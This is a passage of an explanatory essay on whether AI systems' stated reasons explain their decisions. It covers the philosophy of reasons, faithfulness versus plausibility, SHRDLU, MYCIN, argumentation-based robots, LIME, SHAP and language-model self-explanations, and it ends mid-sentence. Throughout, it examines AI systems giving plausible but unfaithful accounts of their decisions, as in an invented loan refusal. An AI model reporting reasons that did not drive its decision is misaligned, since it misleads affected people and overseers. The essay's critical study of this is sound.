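# Machines that give reasons for their decisions, and whether reasons given afterwards can explain them

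## Explaining, justifying and rationalising a decision

Automated systems take part in decisions about loans, medical treatment and parole, and some of them can reply in ordinary language when asked the reason for a decision. The reply may draw on a record the system kept while deciding. It may also come from a separate program, or from the language model that made the decision. Researchers call the study of such replies explainable AI. Much of their disagreement is about what an explanation is, a question that philosophers and psychologists began studying long before them.

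In an invented case, a bank's system refuses a loan. The applicant asks why, and the system replies, "Your debts are too high". A member of the bank's staff then reruns the application, changing one detail at a time. The system still refuses the loan when her debts are halved, but approves it when her postcode is changed to one in a richer district. So her postcode caused the refusal, and her debts made no difference.

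Someone who asks why an applicant was refused may be asking any of at least three things: what caused the refusal, what consideration the decider acted on, or what would make it right to refuse this applicant. Explaining a decision means saying why it came about, while justifying it means saying why it was right or acceptable, whatever caused it.

### Reasons for a decision and reasons behind it

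Philosophers of action distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines a normative reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an action, and a motivating reason as one for which somebody acts. In its example, a finance minister taxes sugary drinks, and the fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. If a corrupt minister introduces the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the reduction in obesity is still a normative reason for the tax, but it is not her motivating reason.

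The reason that explains an action can differ from both the reason that motivates it and the reasons that favour it. When Othello kills Desdemona, her supposed infidelity motivates him and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing, but nothing favours it, since she is innocent. The same could happen at the bank. Suppose a clerical mix-up puts another customer's debts into the applicant's file, and the system refuses her on the ground of heavy debt. The mix-up explains the refusal, but there is no normative reason for it, because she owes very little. The bank might still have an excuse. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry follows the philosopher J. L. Austin in distinguishing between justifying an act, which means claiming that it was right, and excusing it, which means admitting that it was wrong but pleading, for instance, an honest mistake.

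The same earlier version notes that Othello's jealousy also explains the murder without being his reason, since he does not see it as counting in favour of killing Desdemona. A postcode could influence a human loan officer in the same way. The address puts her off and she reads the file more harshly, without ever thinking that people from that district are bad payers. Another officer might think that, and then the postcode is her motivating reason. This distinction is hard to draw for a machine, because it is far from obvious that a scoring system takes anything to count in favour of anything. It is safest to use "motivating reason" for a machine as shorthand for the consideration its decision in fact depended on, without claiming that the machine believes or wants anything. In that sense the postcode was the motivating reason for the refusal, and the chat reply gave a different reason.

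The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the classic statement of the gap in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Someone who hoovers early in the morning may know that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but act on only one of these reasons. The loan fits the pattern if the bank has a sensible limit on debts and the applicant is over it. The bank then had a reason to refuse her and did refuse her, but that reason played no part in its decision.

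Davidson argued that in such cases the person has a reason for acting, and acts, but not because of that reason. He took a reason to consist of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as a desire or a sense of duty, and a belief that the particular action is of that kind. He held that the two together cause the action. His opponents thought that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern of rules and practices. For example, when a driver nears a turn, knows he should signal, and raises his arm, we see that he is signalling. Davidson answered that this shows the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but leaves open whether he raised it for that reason.

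*Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson's paper with making the causal view dominant, but some philosophers still dispute it. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, holds that the opponents Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have met Davidson's challenge, but defends the causal view on other grounds: people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons had no causal part in it. Another difficulty for the causal view is that a person's reasons can cause a movement without the person acting for those reasons. Lecture notes by Speaks (2004), *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quote Davidson's later example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go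 for that reason, or intentionally at all. The causes have to operate "in the right way", which is hard to specify.

The distinction holds whichever side is right about the "because". With a loan system, the bank can also test part of the question by running the same application again with a different postcode, which nobody can do with a loan officer.

An account can therefore succeed at one job and fail at the other. "We refused you because of your postcode" would be true of the cause and a poor justification, since it holds the neighbours' unpaid loans against someone who may have repaid all of hers. "Your debts are too high" may be a good justification, much as a judge on appeal may uphold a ruling on grounds that the first court never considered. As an account of the cause it is false. And when the bank offers it as the consideration on which the system acted, it is a rationalisation: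 an account that presents as the motivating reason something that did not produce the decision. Nobody needs to be lying for that to happen. (Davidson uses "rationalization" for nearly the opposite, an explanation by the agent's real reason, which can confuse anyone who goes from his paper to the literature on AI.)

People easily confuse explaining a decision with justifying it because ordinary speech seldom marks the difference. Davidson pointed out that people often give their reason by stating a fact that would also defend what they did, as in "You stepped on my toes". When a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her debts, its reply has the same form. She will naturally take the reply as both the cause of the refusal and a defence of it. If her debts were not the cause, she may pay some of them off, apply again and be refused again.

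### Why nobody can simply read off the cause

The bank's employee had to rerun the application because she would have learned little from looking inside the system. Many such systems are neural networks, which are long calculations. Numbers that describe the case, such as income, debts and a code for the address, go into the first layer of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer, until the last layer produces a score. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the known outcomes of past cases and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model is a very large neural network trained to predict the next fragment of a text, and it writes by adding one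 predicted fragment after another. Its owner can print out every weight, billions of them in a large model, and still be unable to explain in words why it gave a particular answer. A consideration that a person would name in one word usually spreads across many units, each unit contributes to many considerations, and the effect of one input depends on the others. Language models have improved greatly at their tasks, but their reasoning remains unclear to the people who use them, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026).

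Many language models write a chain of thought before the final answer, a text that works through the problem step by step. Each new piece of text depends on the text before it, so the chain can influence the answer, whereas a reason given only afterwards cannot. But the chain is itself output of the network rather than a record of its calculation, though it can look like one, and tests are needed to find out how far the answer depends on it. The same caution applies to a self-explanation, a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer.

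### Faithfulness and plausibility

Such accounts can be judged mainly by what computer scientists call plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an account is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The bank's reply is highly plausible but not at all faithful. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of an explanation that an image was labelled "cat" because it shows whiskers and a tail, when the prediction may have relied on unrelated texture patterns.

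Faithfulness is also different from correctness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu, who warns against confusing a faithful account of how a model reached its answer with a sound argument for that answer. If a model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, a textbook argument for the answer doesn't describe what the model did. This is the same distinction as the one between explanation and justification, in another field's terms.

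Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an account of the prediction, and believes that the account reflects how the program reached it. An account that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. The judge can't detect this by reading more carefully, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether an account was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the account.

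Accounts of a system's decisions can help people decide better even when the accounts are false. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights the words on which its answer supposedly depended. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, although every highlight is false as a description of what the model did. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning whether an account helps its user achieve a goal, as separate from the other two properties.

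Builders of these systems have some incentive to aim for plausibility because it is easier to observe than faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that both the training of language models and most evaluations of their self-explanations favour plausibility over faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue because people who ask for an explanation want to understand how the decision was made and have not asked to be persuaded that it was correct. That seems right for the loan applicant, at least if she wants to do something about the refusal.

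Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any account short enough to be useful leaves something out, so one case where it departs from the model proves little. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

A post-hoc explanation is one produced after a decision by a process other than the one that made it. The term describes when and how the explanation was produced, not whether it is true. The employee's finding about the postcode is post hoc and correct. The output of a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, may be correct too. Suspicion of post-hoc explanations is still reasonable. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) remark that many people are good at rationalising their own decisions afterwards, and that others do not generally accept these rationalisations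 as adequate explanations. But an explanation taken from the deciding process itself is not automatically credible either. Some researchers thought that attention mechanisms, the parts of a network that weight some pieces of the input more heavily than others, showed directly what a model relied on. Later work cast doubt on that, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that models advertised as "inherently interpretable" must pass the same tests as post-hoc methods.

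### How people explain things to one another

An account of a decision could be faithful and still be of no use to the person who asked for it. "The algorithm output a no" is true of every refusal the bank's system makes. Besold and Uckelman accept it as a reason for the refusal but deny that it explains anything, comparing it to a parent's "because I said so". They hold that an explanation must be relevant to the purpose of the question and enable the hearer to act in a more informed way. More controversially, they add that it need only approximate the truth. To show why purpose matters, they use the question "Why is that car red?" Possible answers are that someone painted it red, that it reflects light of certain wavelengths, or that the dealer had no other colour in stock. Which of these explains the colour depends on whether the question comes up in a physics lesson or in a chat about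 a friend who normally hates red.

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. He complained that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is, and argued that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

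The first finding Miller lists is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. If a refused loan applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me and accept my brother, who owes just as much?", the answer is the postcode. If she asks, "Why did you refuse me outright and not offer a smaller loan?", the answer may be different, perhaps a rule about minimum amounts. A system that cannot tell which alternative the applicant has in mind may give a true answer to a question she did not ask.

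People also select among causes when they explain something. The complete cause of the refusal would include every weight in the network, the past loans in the training data and the cut-off score the bank chose. Hardly anyone wants all of that. People expect one or two causes, and cognitive biases influence which ones they pick. Selection makes a short honest answer possible, but it also makes a misleading answer harder to detect, because an account can mention a minor factor and omit the decisive one without saying anything false.

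Miller also reports that citing causes works better than citing probabilities. Telling the applicant that borrowers from her district default more often than average will not satisfy her unless someone can also say why. Finally, explanations are social, in that people fit them to what they think the listener already believes. A bank's data scientist and a first-time borrower should get different explanations of the same refusal, and both can be faithful.

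Miller also reports de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. If that is right, the applicant who reads "Your debts are too high" will take this to be the reason the machine acted on, as she would if a loan officer had said it.

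## Systems that answer from a record of how they decided

The applicant would be right to take the bank's reply as the machine's actual reason if the system had composed the reply from the material it used in deciding. Programmers have built such systems since about 1970. While deciding, the system stores a decision trace, a record of the options, rules and goals it used. When someone asks for a reason, it looks up the relevant part of the trace and puts it into words.

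### Goals and rules as reasons

SHRDLU, an early example, was a program that moved toy blocks with a simulated robot arm and conversed about them in typed English. To carry out a command, it divided the command into smaller goals, and divided those again, until it reached movements that the arm could make directly. It kept selected parts of the resulting tree of goals, and Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, explains that it used this memory to answer "why" questions.

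In a sample conversation in Winograd (1973), *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, a person asks the program to stack up both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. A green pyramid is standing on the red cube, so the arm has to move it first. One branch of the tree then looks like this, with each goal serving the one above it:

- stack up the red cube, a large red block and a large green cube
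  - put the red cube on the large green cube
    - clean off the red cube
      - get rid of the green pyramid
        - pick up the green pyramid

Later the person asks why the program picked up the pyramid. The program finds that event at the bottom of the branch, moves up one line and replies, "To get rid of it". When the person asks why it did that, it moves up again and answers that it was cleaning off the red cube. After two more questions, it reaches the top of the branch. At the fifth "why" it finds no higher goal and replies, "Because you asked me to". To answer a "how" question, the program moves down the tree instead and lists the steps by which it built the stack.

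These replies are faithful because the goals in the tree are the ones that made the arm move. The program also checks that the event it is asked about happened. When asked why it dropped a block that it never dropped, it replies that it cannot explain "a non-existent event".

But the procedure for answering "why" only looks for the next goal up, so it cannot answer a contrastive question, such as why the program used a green cube when the request also allowed a pyramid. The record also stops at the bottom of the tree. Winograd says that when the program was asked how it performed one of its most basic actions, it could only reply that it was unable to analyse how.

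MYCIN, a medical program that researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, answered questions from a record of its rules, much as SHRDLU did from a record of its goals. It used several hundred if-then rules, drawn from specialists' knowledge, to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend antibiotics. It worked backwards from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that would yield it, trying to establish their conditions, and asking the doctor for any fact that it could not infer. When MYCIN asked for a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply and the conditions it had already established. A second WHY displayed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. Typing HOW listed the rules that had led to a conclusion.

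### Langley's design

Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, reviews such systems and finds them incomplete. The early ones replayed chains of inference but did not deal with physical activities. Some later programs that carried out simulated military missions recorded their decisions and gave reasons on request, but could not state why one course of action was better than another.

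Langley uses the term "explainable agency" for the ability to give the reasons for one's activities on request. A self-driving car with this ability could state that it chose a route because the route had few traffic lights and was still reasonably short. It would have to perform four tasks. While planning, it considers several routes, evaluates them and chooses one, which generates the content of a future explanation. It stores the routes and its reasons for preferring one, indexed so that it can find them again. When asked a question, it turns the question into search cues and retrieves the relevant records. Finally, it communicates the part relevant to the question, in an understandable form and with no more detail than necessary. SHRDLU did something similar for its goals, but Langley also wants a record of the rejected options and how the agent rated them. He does not accept plausible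 rationalisations as a substitute, so he excludes systems whose decisions come from opaque policies learned from large sets of data.

In Langley's terms, an agent has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible, including informal ones such as not cutting in front of another car. It has justified agency if it also explains its activities by those norms. In his example, a man takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, running red lights and at one point driving on the pavement. The driver later explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, and that this mattered more than traffic laws or politeness.

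Langley hypothesizes that any system with explainable and normative agency will also have justified agency, with no further machinery. The hypothesis assumes that a norm can be stored as one more goal. If "do not walk across the neighbour's lawn" is among the agent's goals and affects its choice of path, the trace will contain it, and the agent can cite it like any other goal. The hypothesis doesn't follow from the definitions, because norms might need a richer kind of explanation than goals do, or questions about norms might call for new kinds of answer.

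He proposes to test the hypothesis by building two versions of an existing agent, one that explains its past activities and one that follows norms. Researchers would try each version in a driving simulator, then merge them and see whether the combined agent gave acceptable explanations in terms of norms. The paper reports no such experiment, so the hypothesis is a plausible guess about software design.

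The definition also requires less than the word "justified" suggests. A car could meet it by following most norms and reporting accurately that it had given little weight to cyclists' safety, even if that weighting was wrong.

### Arguments for and against an action

Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, work through an example of a machine that cites norms. Their robot looks after an elderly person and can take six actions: charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage a patient who has not moved for some time, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go and wait for a task.

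The robot first reduces its sensor data to yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has refused medication. A decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about those facts, then scores each action on each of seven duties, where 2 means the action satisfies the duty to a high degree and −2 means it violates the duty to a high degree. Finally, the robot sorts the actions using a "principle" of ten clauses. Each clause sets a minimum difference in score for every duty, and one action is preferable to another if the differences between their scores reach all the minimums in at least one clause. A learning program derived the clauses from ethicists' verdicts on pairs of actions.

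Suppose the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused the medication, and the battery is full. The comparison between warning the patient and charging the battery depends on the seventh clause:

| Duty | Warn | Charge | Difference | Minimum in clause 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Stay ready for work | 0 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Minimise harm to the patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
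| Maximise good to the patient | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Warning is worse than charging for readiness and autonomy, but the clause allows much larger deficits on both. It requires a lead of at least 1 on preventing harm, and warning leads by 2. No clause favours charging over warning.

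Liao and colleagues restate this as a set of arguments. An argument for an action has the form "the ethical consequences of this action are acceptable, so do it". The robot builds one for every action that satisfies at least one duty, here charging, warning, notifying and waiting for a task. An argument against an action, such as charging, has the form "by this clause, and given that the consequences of warning are acceptable, the consequences of charging are not". There are six of these, one for each pair of actions that the principle ranks.

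One argument attacks another if its conclusion denies something that the other assumes. The argument against charging therefore attacks the argument for charging. To decide which arguments to accept, the method looks for a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together attack every outside argument that attacks one of them. In the example, nothing attacks the argument for warning, so the method accepts it. The method also accepts the three arguments that rely on it, which are against charging, notifying and waiting. It rejects the arguments for those three actions, along with any argument that relied on their consequences being acceptable, such as the one that ranks notifying above charging.

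The accepted set has four members and supplies both the action and the reasons. The robot warns the patient because preventing some harm outweighs doing less good and restricting the patient's autonomy somewhat. If someone asks why it did not charge its battery, the answer comes from the argument that defeated charging: preventing harm, even at some cost to autonomy, ranks above staying ready for work. The answer omits the duty to do good because both actions violate it equally. This is the contrastive and selective kind of explanation that Miller found people give one another. When two actions each beat the other under different clauses, there can be more than one acceptable set, and the principle provides no reason to choose between the actions.

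The robot decides by sorting, not by weighing these arguments, but Liao and colleagues prove that the arguments always lead to the same action as the sort. Strictly speaking, the account is post hoc, although it uses the same scores and clauses as the decision. It may still describe a step that never happened. The final order is warn, notify, wait, charge, engage, remind, and a sorting routine could arrive at it without comparing warning with charging directly.

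The same method can give reasons for what the robot takes to be the facts. In another example, the sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged. The argument from "fully charged" to "not low" assumes that the battery is working normally, and another sensor reading contradicts that assumption. So the robot accepts that the battery is low and can give its grounds. A record like this would help the applicant at the bank whose file contains another customer's debts, because it would show which item in the file the system had relied on.

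### Reasons learned from corrections, and arguments from a language model

The care robot's principle comes from verdicts that ethicists gave in advance. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that continues to learn reasons from a human judge. The agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it rewards, and a filter blocks any action that conflicts with the normative reasons it has learned. The agent stores these reasons as rules linking a fact to an obligation, for instance that a person in danger calls for a rescue, and ranks them in case they conflict. When the judge sees the agent do wrong, she names the obligation it neglected and the fact behind it, and the agent revises its rules or their ranking. The record can therefore show why the agent ruled an action out, but it contains no reasons for the choice among permitted actions, which still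 comes from the reward-seeking part.

Language models can also supply the arguments. In 2025 work on "argumentative" language models, Freedman and colleagues have a model write arguments for and against a claim and give each a strength. A fixed formula combines the strengths across the graph of support and attack, and the result determines whether the system accepts the claim. Someone who disagrees can change an argument or its strength and recalculate the verdict. Unlike a self-explanation, the graph determines the verdict, so a user who inspects it can see what the verdict depended on.

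### Giving reasons in a dialogue

A person who hears a reason may want to question it. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, define a protocol for such conversations, meaning a set of rules about who may say what and when. The system explains, the person tries to understand, and they take turns. There are four moves:

- **Query:** the person asks for an argument in support of the decision, or of a premise that the system has used.
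- **Support:** the system gives an argument that it has not given before.
- **Refute:** either side gives a new counterargument.
- **Understand:** either side acknowledges the other's arguments, which is possible only when it has no other move left.

A public log, the "commitment store", holds everything each side has said, and either side may use the other's statements in its counterarguments. The dialogue ends when the person makes the "understand" move. It always ends, because each side has a limited stock of knowledge and may not repeat itself.

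Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate the protocol with letters standing for statements, but their example could be about the loan. The applicant asks why the system refused her. It replies that she changed jobs in March and that the bank requires six months in the same job. She objects that she has a guarantor, which removes that requirement, and the system replies that the guarantee has lapsed. When she asks why, it says the guarantor has signed nothing since January. She counters with one of the system's own commitments, that she changed jobs in March. Guarantors sign a new form whenever a borrower changes jobs, so hers must have signed something since January. The system has no counterargument left and makes the "understand" move. She has no further challenge either, so the dialogue ends.

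The refusal stands even though the applicant won the last exchange. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every dialogue that ends is successful, but they define success as the person being able to derive the decision from what the system has told her, which is why they chose "understand" over "agree". The applicant knows why the system refused her, and she may also have shown that the refusal was wrong. A bank that wanted to let customers contest its decisions would also need a rule that reopened the case when a challenge went unanswered.

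They also tested the approach with 97 participants, who read about a household robot that had lost its internet connection and asked it why. One group of 49 received a single explanation. The other 48 could choose from four prepared questions and keep asking for as long as they liked. On a four-question comprehension test, the first group averaged 0.30 correct answers and the second 2.60. Satisfaction was 2.94 out of 5 in the first group and 3.57 in the second.

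The gap in comprehension is very large, but the study doesn't show that dialogue caused it. People could learn more by asking questions than the single explanation told them, so the second group may have done better simply because it had more facts. Each question had four options, so guessing would have produced about one correct answer. The first group did much worse than that, perhaps because the background story made some wrong answers attractive. In the second group, the 37 people who asked more than one question averaged 3.02 and the 11 who stopped after one averaged 1.18, but those who asked more may have been more diligent to begin with. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same facts, one as a single text and the other through questions. The robot was also simulated and its answers were prepared, so the study tested a way of presenting reasons, not a machine's access to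 its own reasons.

### What a record leaves out

A complete trace can be too long for anyone to follow. When Vasileiou and colleagues ran dialogues between two programs, those with the largest stores of knowledge and the most disagreement took more than 500 moves on average. Liao and colleagues say that a chain of deductions may be clear to some people but will remain opaque to others. They hope that arguments will be easier to follow, but they did not test this on users. Somebody has to shorten the record, and the shortened version can again mislead by leaving things out.

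A trace shows which rule the system applied, but not why anyone adopted it. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN's successors, illustrated this in 1983 with a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The program could cite the rule, but the rule did not include the reason for it, which is that the drug accumulates in growing bones and discolours permanent teeth. A doctor who did not know this could not tell when an exception might be reasonable. Similarly, the care robot can cite clause 7 but cannot justify it, because its clauses summarise ethicists' verdicts on particular cases and the system does not link a clause to those cases. Liao and colleagues leave that to future work.

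The gap is wider where a learned component supplies the material for the arguments. The care robot's decision tree gives warning a score of −1 on autonomy and notifying a score of −2, and this difference alone puts warning first. The argument graph takes both scores as given, but an engineer can still trace the branch of the tree that produced each one. When a language model writes the arguments and rates their strength, the graph shows exactly how the ratings led to the verdict, but not how the model arrived at the ratings. If the user asks the model why it rated one argument so highly, it will write an answer that does not come from the graph.

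## Systems that compose their reasons after deciding

Some systems use one process to make a decision and another to compose the reasons for it. A language model that defends its own ratings is one example, but engineers chose this design long before language models existed. Around 1990, Michael Wick and William Thompson proposed it for expert systems, programs such as MYCIN that apply rules collected from specialists. They thought that a record of how such a program reached its decision was a poor explanation for most users.

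### Reconstructed explanations

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, complained that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, reports that these traces included variable names from the program's code and rules that only did bookkeeping or saved computing time. The systems gave a novice the same explanation they gave their designer.

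Wick and Thompson therefore separated the line of reasoning, which the expert system followed, from the line of explanation, which a second program constructed for the user. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes how Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, did this. The expert system produced clues about its reasoning, and a filter passed some of them to an explanation module. This module searched its own knowledge of the subject for concepts that would justify the clues, and another module put the result into ordinary language. The clues tied the explanation to the expert system's real reasoning, but the explanation could connect them in ways the expert system had not.

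The model for this was the human expert. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, points out that experts remember only part of how they solved a problem. When someone asks, they rebuild an account from what they remember and other knowledge, such as textbook material. Wick suggests that this freedom to use other knowledge may be one reason human explanations are so good. If a program's method was too complicated for a particular user, the program could describe a different method that the user would understand. Wick also hoped that composing a justification for a rule the program had learned from experience would expose exceptions that the learning procedure had missed.

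*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes RIETO, a tool that answers questions about plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe without using the trace. It needs only the task, the finished plan, a store of rules and the user's question. If the user asks why a cutting tool has an insert of size 15, for example, RIETO collects the rules that recommend an insert size and keeps those whose conditions hold for the job. Of those that agree with the plan, it displays the most specific: for cuts with a medium chip section, use a square insert of size 15. On request, it also names the textbook the rule came from. If every applicable rule recommends a size other than 15, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the choice.

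RIETO would give the same reply about a plan that a person had drawn up, so the reply can't be evidence of how the plan was made, only a justification of it. Kühn and Birk ask whether this deceives the user. They concede that engineers checking a system need the trace, but argue that a user mainly needs to know whether the plan is good. A tool that examines one choice at a time can also use knowledge that the planning program had to ignore in order to finish.

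That is a fair argument for someone operating a lathe, though Kühn and Birk only assume that the tool's judgement will be better than the planner's. The answers to "why?" also favour the plan, because once RIETO finds a rule that supports it, it leaves out applicable rules that support something else. The user sees those rules only by asking "why not?" about an alternative or requesting everything known about the choice. The loan applicant would be worse off with such a tool, because she needs to know what would change the decision, and the best argument for refusing her may not mention it.

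### LIME: a straight line near one case

RIETO had rules to search, but a neural network has none. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, recommend using a model that people can understand directly when its inputs are few and meaningful. With millions of inputs, as in text or images, such models perform much worse than neural networks. A method that explains afterwards can work with whichever model performs best, but its explanation differs from how the model operates.

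Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published one of the best-known methods of this kind, LIME, in 2016. The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME never looks inside the model. It builds a surrogate that imitates the model only in the neighbourhood of one case:

1. Take the case, such as a refused loan application, and make many altered copies of it by changing details such as income or debts.
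2. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear formula to the scores, meaning one that multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Errors on heavily weighted copies count for more.
5. Report those fixed numbers, the coefficients, as the importance of each feature in this decision.

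The first two steps automate what the bank's employee did when she changed the applicant's debts and then her postcode.

Suppose a model computes the score f(x, y) = xy, where x is income in tens of thousands and y is years in the current job, and the bank approves scores of 9 or more. An applicant with x = 2 and y = 3 scores 6, so the bank refuses her. Take four copies of her application, with each feature one unit higher or lower:

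| x | y | Model's score, xy | Fitted score, 3x + 2y − 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 11 |

The copies are equally far from the original, so they get equal weight. Raising x from 1 to 3 adds 4 points when y is 2 and 8 points when y is 4. The average is 6 points for two units, which gives x a coefficient of 3. The same calculation gives y a coefficient of 2. In the language of calculus, the slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. Another applicant, with x = 5 and y = 1, scores 5, and for him the coefficients are 1 and 5. (LIME draws its copies at random, so in practice the numbers would only come close to these.)

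The same model refuses both people, but LIME gives income as the main reason for her refusal and time in the job as the main reason for his. Both accounts are good advice, since one more unit of income would bring her to 9 points and one more year would bring him to 10. But neither account shows that the model multiplies the two features, and neither applies to the other person. The line fitted to her case gives him 3 × 5 + 2 × 1 − 6 = 11 points, enough for approval.

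Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make the same point in *Justifiability and AI* with two applicants called Steve and Stacey. A straight line that touches a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere. This is one of their reasons for calling such accounts rationalisations.

LIME's reasons also depend on settings that an applicant never sees. Suppose LIME could query only the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. With the four copies in the table, the model approves only the last, and income and years come out as equally important. With copies half a unit away, the model refuses all four, because the highest product, 2.5 × 3.5 = 8.75, is still too low. The fitted line is then flat, so neither feature appears to matter.

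### SHAP: sharing out the score

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain or cost. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, her ride costs 10 dollars and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob books first, his ride costs 15 dollars because his passenger rating is worse, and adding Alice costs another 5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice's share is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.50 dollars and Bob's is (10 + 15)/2 = 12.50, which add up to the 20-dollar fare. SHAP treats the features as passengers and the prediction as the fare. It adds the features one at a time, using values from comparison cases for those not yet added, and averages each feature's effect on the prediction over all the orders. Ten features can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so practical versions approximate the average.

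SHAP and LIME can disagree about the same refusal without either being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the first applicant's score would move if her own details changed slightly, and it ranked her income above her years in the job. SHAP divides up the gap between her score and someone else's, so a different comparison would produce different shares. Suppose she, with 6 points, is compared with someone who has one unit of income and one year in the job, and so 1 point. Starting from that person's details, changing income to match hers adds 1 point, and then changing years adds 4. In the other order, years add 2 and income then adds 3. SHAP averages the two orders, so income gets 2 of the 5 points between them and years get 3. A chat reply such as "mainly because of your income" does not make clear whether it means the effect of a small change or a share of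 the gap.

### Rationales learned from human players

LIME and SHAP produce numbers, which a person or program must still put into words. In 2018, Upol Ehsan and colleagues described a system that learned to produce the words directly. They used the video game Frogger, in which the player steers a frog across a busy road and a river. People explained their moves aloud as they played, and the researchers paired each remark with the move and the state of the game. A neural network of the kind used to translate between languages then learned to turn a state and a move into a remark.

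The researchers attached this network to a program that had learned to play by trial and error. When the program moved the frog forward, the network might produce a sentence like "I saw a gap between the cars, so I went". The program chose moves using numerical estimates of how well each would turn out, and it may have had nothing corresponding to the idea of a gap. The network had no access to those estimates, so it would produce the same sentence for any player who made that move in that position, including one who moved at random.

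Ehsan and colleagues called their method "rationalization". They wanted it to give the kind of account a person might give for the same behaviour, quickly enough to accompany the action and clearly enough for people who know nothing about machine learning. They did not intend it to describe how the program decided. At best, an explanation correctly points out something in the game that a human player would have found relevant.

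### How a language model writes a self-explanation

The same language model can make a decision and then write the explanation for it. Suppose a bank gives a model a loan file and the model writes "Refused". The model calculated a probability for every fragment of text in its vocabulary, and the software running it picked one, often at random, weighted by those probabilities. When the applicant types "Why?", her question is added to the text, and the model continues it in the same way. Its explanation is therefore a likely continuation of the conversation and isn't looked up in a record of the decision.

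Likely continuations can be false in ways that are hard to notice. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) reports that its authors asked ChatGPT to summarise one of their own papers. ChatGPT invented the names of the paper's authors and gave their framework three dimensions instead of two. The invented dimension was so plausible that the paper's first author almost missed it, even with the paper to check against. A loan applicant who is given reasons for a decision has nothing comparable to check them against.

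A self-explanation can draw on more than the visible words, however. As the network processes a fragment, each of its layers produces intermediate results, and the network can use these again when it processes later fragments. Some of the calculation that led to "Refused" is therefore still within reach when the model writes its reasons. How much is within reach, and whether the reasons can affect the decision, depends on the order of writing:

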